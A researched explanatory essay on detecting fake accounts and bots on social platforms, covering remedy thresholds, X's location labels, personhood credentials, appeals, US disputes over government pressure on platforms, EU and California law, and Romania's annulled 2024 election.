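Suppose removing a fake account prevents 10 units of harm and removing a genuine one causes 90. The platform should remove an account only if it is more than 90 percent sure the account is fake. A daily limit on posts might prevent 6 units of harm if the account is fake and cause 2 if it is genuine, which gives a threshold of 25 percent. A public "bot" label might prevent 4 and cause 16, so its threshold would be 80 percent. If Dana, the invented newcomer from the classifier example, had a 60 percent chance of being fake, the platform should limit Dana's posting but not apply the label or remove the account.

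The label has a high threshold because it can destroy a real person's credibility while doing little to stop a bot from posting. The values for B and C are judgements, and platforms and users will disagree about them. The probability also has to account for how rare fake accounts are, which a raw detector score doesn't do.

| Remedy | Cost to a genuine user | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Loses followers, posts and contacts | The platform can restore the account, but not a missed event |
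| Reduced reach | Fewer people see the posts | Easy, if the user discovers it |
| Rate limit | Can't post as often | Easy, though some posts will be too late |
| Bot label | Readers dismiss a real person | Screenshots may outlast the label |
| Country label | May expose an exile or make a resident look foreign | The platform can correct it, but not make people forget it |
| Payment | Excludes people who can't afford it | The platform can waive the fee |
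| Identity check | Excludes people without documents and may expose a name | Nobody can recall a leaked name |
| Personhood credential | Excludes people without one, and may make a ban permanent | Depends on both the platform and the issuer |

A fast appeal lowers the threshold for removal. If human reviewers restored mistakenly removed accounts within a day, the harm from a mistaken removal in the example might fall from 90 to 10, and the threshold from 90 to 50 percent. But the harm would stay high in the week before a protest or an election, when a day's delay does more damage. The harm from mild remedies also adds up when a platform applies them to millions of people. Platforms need to take particular care when they reduce an account's reach, because users who don't know about it can't appeal.

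### Country labels on X

In November 2025, X began using a profile screen called "About this account" to show where it thought each account was based. The screen also shows how many times the username has changed, and may include a warning that the location is unreliable because of a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's internet address. Users can show a broad region instead of a country, but Human Rights Watch found no option to hide the location entirely.

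X's location labels exposed some apparent deception. X labeled an account called @American as based in Pakistan and a popular Ivanka Trump fan account as based in Nigeria, and later suspended both, according to Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025). Linvill's team already suspected Iran of running a group of accounts that posed as British supporters of Scottish independence. When he checked them with the feature, he found that one had connected through an Iranian version of the app. A label is most useful as additional evidence about an account that investigators already have reason to suspect.

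Other country labels were wrong. X placed the American author Hank Green in Japan, Fortune (2025) reports. It placed Philip Mai, a social media researcher in Toronto, in Germany, which he had recently visited. It also placed a Canadian political party in the United States because of the software the party used to publish its posts, according to Lethbridge News Now. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, blamed an outdated location database and sign-ups through VPNs, Social Media Today reports. The company had previously rejected country labels, partly because it feared bad actors would manipulate them, according to an employee quoted in Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything*.

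People soon used the labels to discredit one another. The Israeli government denounced "fake 'Gazan' accounts", apparently including one that X labelled as connected through a British app store. The account's owner posted a video of himself among tents and said he had left Gaza only once, to study in London in 2012. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab worried that the label would become "a convenient foil to dismiss any account that we disagree with".

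In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) studied the labels' effect on 8,200 accounts that claimed to be in the US and mentioned American politics in their profiles. X placed half of them in the US and half abroad. The researchers compared how much each group posted in the seven weeks before the labels appeared and the fourteen weeks afterwards.

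This design, called difference-in-differences, yielded an estimated decline of about 13 percent in posting by the mismatched accounts, relative to what was expected. For example, the decline would be 13 percent if they went from 10 posts a week to 8 while the matched accounts went from 10 to 9.2, because 8/9.2 is 0.87. The estimated decline was 29 percent for accounts in Africa and 24 percent for those in Asia, but close to zero for those in Europe. Engagement with each post did not change detectably, perhaps because the label appears on a profile and not beside the posts.

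Before the labels appeared, the mismatched accounts had posted more about cryptocurrency and shared more scams and misleading content than the matched ones. They were not significantly more left- or right-leaning, and their posts were less toxic. Many were therefore probably trying to make money rather than run a foreign political campaign.

Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that some owners may really have moved abroad. They consider this more likely for accounts in Europe and North America than in Africa and Asia, which would fit the regional pattern. Fear could also contribute to the pattern, since an exile in Asia may have more reason than an American retiree in Spain to stop posting once X reveals their location. The 13 percent decline is good evidence that the labels changed behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much of the lost activity was deceptive.

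### Payment and identity checks

Charging for accounts makes a large network more expensive, but a well-funded operation can pay. If verification cost $8 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost $8,000 a month, a tiny fraction of the IRA's monthly budget. The same fee could exclude a genuine user in a poor country. The blue check mark that X now sells is weak evidence of who owns an account.

Checking identity documents makes it harder to open accounts for invented people, but it also creates a record linking a legal name to an account, even if the public sees only a pseudonym. A hacker, a dishonest employee or a government might obtain that record. Operators can also use stolen documents, as the IRA allegedly did, and AI-generated video makes remote face checks less reliable.

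### Proving personhood without revealing a name

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to prove that someone is a person without revealing which person. An issuer, such as a government or a charity, gives each eligible person at most one digital credential. The person then uses it to open accounts under pseudonyms that neither the issuer nor the platforms can connect. Adler and colleagues don't endorse a particular design.

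Carol's phone creates a long secret number. A tax office confirms that Carol has never had a credential and signs the number digitally without seeing it. When Carol joins a forum, the phone calculates

pseudonym = F(secret, name of the forum)

F is a one-way function, so the same inputs always give the same pseudonym, but nobody can work backwards from it to the secret. If Carol tries to open a second account, the forum will receive the same pseudonym and refuse. For another website, the phone produces a different pseudonym. The two websites can't tell that both pseudonyms belong to Carol, even if they compare records with the tax office.

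The forum also has to check that the pseudonym comes from a number the tax office signed. Carol's phone shows this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The phone does with mathematics what Carol could do to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls differ in colour. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Carol says whether they were swapped. If she were guessing, she would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. The friend becomes sure that the colours differ without learning which ball is red.

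A platform could allow one account per credential, or limit how many posts each can support in a day. Under the one-account limit, an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would need 1,000 people's credentials. This would be a serious obstacle for an AI swarm, however well the software wrote.

Credentials that prove a person is behind an account would be less effective against a troll factory. Each employee is a real person who could get a credential, and operators could pay other people for theirs. The credential proves only that a person obtained it, so the holder could still let a language model write every post. A government that issues credentials could also create some for people who don't exist and use them in its own influence operation. Platforms would have to decide which issuers to trust, and excluding a government's credentials could shut out its real citizens.

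Adler and colleagues also warn of unequal access, threats to free expression, the power of issuers and platforms, and attacks or errors. Even a secure credential can't hide a user's internet address or writing style, which might identify them. People who don't trust the promise of privacy may avoid saying anything risky.

Personhood credentials could also make a mistaken ban much worse. Today, someone who loses an account can usually open another. With a credential, the platform would recognise the same pseudonym and refuse. This ability to block repeat offenders is one of the system's main attractions, but because of it, platforms should require stronger evidence for a ban and offer a better appeal. Credentials would do the least harm as an optional way for flagged users to clear their names, with alternatives for people who don't have a credential.

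### What appeals can reveal

The Santa Clara Principles, content moderation standards that EFF and other groups wrote, call for human review and a timely chance to provide more information. People on the Hamilton 68 list had neither, because they didn't know they were on it. The organisers in Washington could respond only after Facebook had disabled their event.

The EU now requires platforms to record many of their moderation decisions in a public database. An entry gives the type of restriction, the reason, and whether the platform used automation to find the content or make the decision. Platforms don't have to file entries for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers a lot of ordinary spam. Entries don't record whether the user appealed or won, so the database can show how often platforms report suspending accounts but not how often those suspensions were mistaken.

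In their separate transparency reports under the same EU law, platforms must state how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and the median time they took to decide. They must also give indicators of the error rate of their automated moderation. These figures help to assess bot detection only if a platform reports fake-account cases separately from other disputes, such as those about nudity or copyright.

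Even then, the share of appeals that succeed does not show how many removals were mistaken. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 accounts, 100 of them genuine. Forty genuine owners and 60 operators of fake accounts appeal, and the platform restores 30 genuine accounts and 6 fake ones. It has reversed 36 percent of the appealed removals and 3.6 percent of all removals, but 10 percent of all removals were mistakes. Of the other 70 genuine owners, 10 appealed and lost, and 60 did not appeal and may have given up or missed the notice.

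Independent reviewers could estimate the error rate much better by checking a random sample of removed accounts, whether or not the owners had appealed. If the true error rate were 10 percent, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within three percentage points of it. The reviewers would need the platform's private login and device records.

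## Government involvement, law and access to data

Governments can give platforms evidence that the platforms' own staff would probably not find, as the FBI did before two of the takedowns Facebook reported in October 2020. Governments can also threaten platforms with fines, lawsuits or new regulation, so a platform may take an official's tip about a suspicious account as an order. Since 2020, Americans have argued in Congress and the courts over whether officials were informing platforms or pressuring them.

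### The Election Integrity Partnership

Much of the dispute concerns the Election Integrity Partnership (EIP), which tracked rumours about voting during the 2020 election. The Stanford Internet Observatory ran it with the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The EIP could receive tips from election officials, civil society groups and the State Department's Global Engagement Center (GEC), an office for countering foreign propaganda. The partnership opened a "ticket" for each rumour, and its analysts decided whether to alert a platform.

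Republicans in Congress saw this as a way around the First Amendment, which forbids the government to suppress lawful speech. In November 2023 the House Judiciary Committee published *The Weaponization of 'Disinformation' Pseudo-experts and Bureaucrats*, which accused the partnership of being part of a federal censorship operation. Under this argument, officials need not have given orders, because a platform that wants the government's goodwill on antitrust, or on its liability for what users post, may act on a polite suggestion. The user whose post disappears may never learn that an official was involved. The House Small Business Committee (2024) added that federal agencies had funded and promoted organisations that tried to cut off the income of news outlets because of the outlets' lawful speech.

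The House Judiciary Committee's *How the FBI 'Prebunked' A True Story About the Biden Family's Corruption* (2024) argues that the FBI's contacts with platforms before the 2020 election led the platforms to suppress accurate reporting as if it were a Russian operation. Twitter did block links to a New York Post story about Hunter Biden's laptop for about two days. If officials repeatedly tell a company to expect a foreign leak, its staff may mistake genuine material for one.

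The main reply is DiResta's *The "GEC Files" Don't Show a Censorship Operation* (2026). She helped run the partnership, and Congress subpoenaed her over it, so she is defending her own work. But the House Judiciary Committee published the ticket data, so others can check her figures.

The partnership processed 639 relevant tickets, and its own analysts opened most of them. The GEC sent 15, of which 13 named a foreign state outlet or proxy, such as RT. Analysts raised nine of the 15 with technology companies. They marked several others as out of scope or answered them with a form letter. According to DiResta, the GEC did not request removal in any of the 15. Across the project, platforms took no detectable action on 65 percent of the web addresses the partnership reported to them. They labelled 21 percent, removed 13 percent and put a warning screen in front of 1 percent.

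These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that the government used the partnership to censor millions of posts, but they don't show that the tips had no effect. Outsiders usually can't detect when a platform has reduced a post's reach, so "no detectable action" may include some posts that fewer people saw. The figures also don't show what platforms would have done without the partnership. If they would have removed 10 percent of the posts anyway, the reports led to the removal of only another 3 percent.

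The partnership also went well beyond looking for fake accounts. Its founders expected foreign actors to spread most of the false claims about the election, but most came from Donald Trump and his circle, so the analysts spent much of their time on what real Americans were posting under their own names. Government participation in such a project is harder to justify than a government tip about a troll network, because tracking rumours requires judging whether posts are true, while enforcing Facebook's rule against coordinated inauthentic behaviour does not.

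### The "GEC files"

On 21 August 2026 Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, posted documents on X that she called proof that the partnership had "functioned as a government censorship-by-proxy operation". Before the release, senators warned in a letter published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that any such disclosure would rely on "cherry-picked information".

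Rogers's main example was a ticket about leaked video calls in which left-wing activists and federal employees discussed what to do after the election. A GEC analyst had found tweets about the calls while looking for foreign propaganda. The analyst told the partnership that possible links to Americans prevented further investigation, but that foreign media were likely to amplify the material. Three days later, the analyst reported that Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, was doing so.

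This ticket gives Rogers's argument some support, because an official who was not allowed to investigate Americans passed their posts to a group that was. But the official plausibly cited foreign involvement, a suspicion that soon proved correct, and did not ask for the posts to be removed. Rogers also cited 475,581 tweets that the partnership had "tracked" on the subject. DiResta explains that researchers counted those tweets after the election to measure how far the story had spread. The researchers had not sent the tweets to Twitter. The large total also suggests that nobody suppressed the story very effectively.

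### *Murthy v. Missouri* and the settlements

Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the Biden administration in 2022 over pressure on platforms to remove posts about COVID-19, elections and other subjects. The case produced more than 20,000 pages of documents, the Louisiana Attorney General's Office says in *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* A federal judge, Terry Doughty, ordered officials to stop, and an appeals court narrowed the order. DiResta notes that the appeals court removed the State Department from the order after finding "no indication" that officials at the department's Global Engagement Center had flagged specific content for censorship.

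The Supreme Court threw out the order in June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs lacked standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant probably caused and that a court order could remedy. A plaintiff seeking an order about future conduct must also show that the injury is likely to recur. Platforms had their own reasons for removing posts about COVID-19 and had begun doing so before many of the officials' messages. The six-justice majority therefore found too little evidence that particular officials had caused the removal of particular plaintiffs' posts, or would do so again.

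The Court's majority did not decide whether the Biden administration officials had violated the First Amendment. Three justices dissented and called the officials' conduct "blatantly unconstitutional".

The government changed its position before the case ended. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump issued an order accusing the previous administration of censoring Americans. In March 2026 his Justice Department signed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the decree bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from threatening Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. It also bars the agencies from directing or vetoing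 a platform's moderation decisions.

The decree is narrower than some who celebrated it implied. It lasts ten years and protects only the accounts of the individual plaintiffs and the two states' official accounts, according to Particle News' *Judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*. It also explicitly allows agencies to give platforms information "that the companies are free to use as they wish", so an official can still tell X that a group of accounts seems to belong to a Russian troll factory.

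In April 2026 the Justice Department settled *Daily Wire v. Department of State*, in which media companies accused the GEC of funding and promoting tools for suppressing their work. The judge had refused to dismiss the case and had allowed the plaintiffs to gather evidence. *Hines v. Stamos*, a suit against people who ran the Election Integrity Partnership, failed in the summer of 2026. DiResta reports that after years of evidence-gathering, the plaintiffs had not established that the partnership caused the removal of their posts.

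The settlements are weak evidence of what officials did, because by then both sides condemned the previous administration. The dismissal of *Hines* is more informative about the partnership, because the defendants in that case contested the claims.

### What closed, and what detection lost

While these cases continued, much of the American system for finding foreign influence operations closed.

| Body | What happened | Reason given |
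|---|---|---|
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Stopped its election research in 2024 | Stanford cited expiring grants and denied yielding to pressure |
| Global Engagement Center | Closed in December 2024, after Congress did not renew it | Republicans said it had helped to censor Americans |
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025 | To free resources and prevent political abuse of prosecutors' powers |
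| CISA's staff working on election disinformation | CISA put them on leave in February 2025 | The administration said CISA had strayed from its mission |
| The GEC's successor at the State Department | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April 2025 | Rubio said he was ending government-sponsored censorship |

No court required any of these closures. Stanford's explanation is incomplete, since DiResta reports that the university spent at least a million dollars responding to investigations and lawsuits. A grant-funded research group can hardly sustain such expenses for many years, even if it wins every case.

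The most obvious loss is the tips that the FBI task force passed on to platforms. Without it, an agency that learns of a fake account from an informant or an intercepted message has a less clear way to warn the platform. The FBI's investigation of the 968 accounts on X began with a tip of this kind from another agency.

Independent checking also became harder. DiResta recalls that researchers who received the posts from a takedown could follow the same operation across several sites, and sometimes contradicted the platform's account of it. They also investigated covert operations that contractors ran for the Pentagon. When X announced its suspected Chinese bot farm in August 2026, it gave outsiders only screenshots. Rogers welcomed the announcement as a "shift toward counterspeech and exposure". DiResta replied that her group and the old Twitter had already been exposing such operations.

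Nobody knows how many operations have gone unnoticed as a result, although Graphika, Clemson University and the AI developers still investigate.

The State Department has since resumed some of this work. FDD, a Washington think tank, describes a leaked cable showing that the department planned a more active role against foreign influence (FDD, 2026). In August 2026, five days after Rogers posted her documents, a department contractor advertised for an analyst to investigate coordinated campaigns and map bot networks, with partners including academics.

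### California's bot law

A law can also place duties on the people who run bots. California's bot-disclosure law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to communicate online with a person in California if the operator

- intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity, and
- does so to deceive them about the content, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote.

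An operator can comply by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. The law does not require platforms to find or remove bots.

The law is narrow largely because the First Amendment protects much deceptive and anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it ruled that a false statement does not lose its protection just because it is false. Requiring a label on every automated account would affect satirists, artists and activists who use bots without harmfully deceiving anyone. Enforcing the requirement could also force people wrongly accused of being bots to reveal their identity to prove otherwise.

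California's law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", so it does not cover trolls who type their own posts. It probably also does not cover someone who asks a chatbot for fifty comments and pastes them in. The posts about data centres that OpenAI traced to users in China were political, but a prosecutor would still have to connect them to a sale or a vote. California would struggle to identify an operator in St Petersburg, let alone fine one, even for a clear violation. The law is more useful against a domestic company that can be sued and has a reputation to protect.

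### The Digital Services Act

The European Union puts most of the responsibility on platforms. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes the heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create, including risks to elections and public debate, and consider how fake accounts and automation contribute. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. Outside auditors check compliance, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

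The DSA does not set an acceptable number of bots or specify how to find them. A platform can therefore choose a mild remedy, such as a limit on posting, but the Commission has a lot of discretion over what counts as enough.

*The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) mainly criticizes that discretion. The House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority based the report on documents the committee subpoenaed from technology companies. Its best evidence concerns Slovakia's 2023 election. Four days before the vote, the Commission sent TikTok a list of at least 63 "problematic accounts". The list included a note that one account "most probably complies" with TikTok's rules. TikTok banned 19 of the accounts and found that 16 had few or no violations.

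TikTok evidently used its own judgement, but its position was very different from that of a company receiving a ticket from Stanford undergraduates, because the body that sent the list could fine TikTok under the DSA, which had just come into force for the largest platforms. A separate agency with no power to punish platforms would be a better source of such tips.

*US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* (Nuttall, 2026) reports that the Commission dismissed the report's allegations as "pure nonsense". The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a reply to an earlier report from the same committee, argues that the law requires platforms to remove illegal content, much as American laws on copyright and child abuse images do. That describes part of the DSA fairly, but platforms also have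 a broader duty to reduce systemic risks, which can affect how they treat lawful posts.

### Access to platform data

Article 40 of the DSA may matter more to detection than the rules on risk, because it gives researchers two ways to obtain data. Researchers who study systemic risks and meet certain conditions can ask a large platform for public data, such as posts and follower counts. To get non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks the project's purpose, funding, independence and security. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

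Detailed rules for this second procedure took effect in October 2025. In principle, researchers could use the procedure to study who saw a network's posts or to get the login records they need to check a sample of removed accounts.

Enforcement has been slow. The Commission issued its first DSA fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million. It found that X had failed to give researchers proper access to public data, had kept an inadequate archive of advertisements, and had misled users by selling blue check marks that used to indicate a verified identity. The House Judiciary Committee calls these violations a pretext for punishing a platform that defends free speech. It also objects that the decision would make an American company hand Americans' data to researchers around the world.

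The objection about Americans' data deserves an answer because influence operations cross borders. A researcher in Berlin who studies a network aimed at Germany may need to see its American accounts, but the Americans who replied to those accounts never agreed to be studied. Regulators can reduce this problem by approving only narrow requests and having researchers analyse the data on secure systems. The complaint about check marks is less convincing because many users had learned to treat the badge as evidence of identity, and operators who bought one benefited from that.

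In October 2025 the Commission also reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too difficult for researchers to get public data. The companies can respond before the Commission decides whether they violated the law.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known nationalist, unexpectedly came first in the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 and was due to face Elena Lasconi in a runoff. On 6 December, two days after Romania's president declassified intelligence files about the campaign, the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. The decision was unanimous, according to OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania's Cancelled Presidential Elections* (2024).

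According to VSquare, an investigative news site, the files described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became much more active in the two weeks before the vote. Another group of 797 accounts, created in 2016, had done little until 11 November. Supporters received instructions through a Telegram channel on what to post, which emojis to use and how to get around TikTok's checks. The intelligence services suggested that Russia was involved.

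According to the files, each account had its own internet address to avoid detection, but 25,000 genuine supporters would also have had many different addresses. Instructions on Telegram show that somebody was organising people, but campaign volunteers do that too. Advice on evading TikTok's checks and the sudden revival of hundreds of old accounts are more suspicious, particularly if the accounts all returned on the same day, but neither shows who was responsible.

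TikTok disputed the central claim. On 7 December it told the Commission that it had neither found nor received "any evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts" associated with Georgescu's campaign, according to documents that the House Judiciary Committee obtained. TikTok had found three covert operations during the election period, none of them from Russia. Only one promoted Georgescu, and it was based in Romania and had fewer than 2,000 followers.

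TikTok later reported a much larger network. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) describes 27,217 accounts that used a seller of fake engagement to post comments promoting Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR. The number is close to the one in the intelligence files, but that doesn't prove the accounts were the same. Romania Insider dates the activity to December 2024, after the first round, and a customer of any nationality could have bought the comments. Still, TikTok's later finding weakens the House committee's argument, which relies heavily on what TikTok had found by mid-December. TikTok also had an interest in minimising the problem, because regulators were asking whether it had done enough.

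Later that month, Romanian media, citing evidence from the tax authority, reported that the centre-right National Liberal Party had paid for a TikTok campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. This could explain some of the influencers' videos that investigators had attributed to Russia. It would not by itself explain the revived accounts or the purchased comments, and several groups may have been promoting him at once.

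Even the legal reason for the annulment is in dispute. The court's ruling cited the opaque use of digital technology and campaign spending that Georgescu had not declared. In November 2026 Nicușor Dan, who won the rerun and is now president, said that the reason was undeclared spending and not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). Less than a week later, he said that Georgescu had links to Russia and had benefited from a Russian disinformation campaign (24 Канал, 2026, *Російський слід у виборах Румунії*). The two statements are compatible, since a Russian campaign could have existed without being the legal basis for the ruling. The court's president, Simina Tănăsescu, put more emphasis on technology, saying that the ruling drew the world's attention to the risks of digital technology and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*).

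Undeclared spending is in some ways a firmer reason than bots for annulling the election, because investigators can trace payments without deciding which accounts are genuine. But if a rival party paid for some of the videos, it matters a great deal whether Georgescu knew about them.

None of the published evidence shows how many votes the accounts changed. Georgescu had about 350,000 more votes than either Lasconi or the third-placed candidate, Marcel Ciolacu. The campaign would have had to win him more than 230,000 votes to put him in the runoff, even if they all came equally from those two rivals. That is about nine votes for each of the 25,000 alleged accounts, which is possible in a country with millions of TikTok users, but the number of accounts doesn't show that it happened. A court could reasonably annul an election for serious illegality without proof that it changed the result,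 but it would then need especially good evidence of the illegality, because annulment overrides millions of voters who did nothing wrong.

The authorities' other actions made the decision harder to defend. According to the House committee, Romanian officials asked TikTok to remove a post because it was "disrespectful and insults the PSD party", which was then in government. They later told the company that "all materials containing Calin Georgescu images must be removed". TikTok refused to take down private citizens' posts supporting him. These requests give Georgescu's supporters good reason to distrust the officials who made them, but they don't show that the allegations about fake accounts were false.

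The Commission opened a formal investigation of TikTok on 17 December 2024. It is examining whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks to the election under Articles 34 and 35, and draws on the Romanian files and TikTok's own documents, according to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024). In January 2026 the Commission was still collecting facts. A finding against TikTok would show that its precautions were inadequate, but would not establish whether Russia ran the accounts.

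Romania's election authority barred Georgescu from the rerun in May 2025. In November 2026 AUR published its own report of more than 400 pages, which accuses the court, the intelligence services and the Commission, according to Rachieru's *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024* (2026). AUR is not a neutral investigator, because it was one of the beneficiaries of the network that TikTok reported. But there is no official account to compare with AUR's. Dan has promised a report, but none had appeared two years after the annulment, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026).
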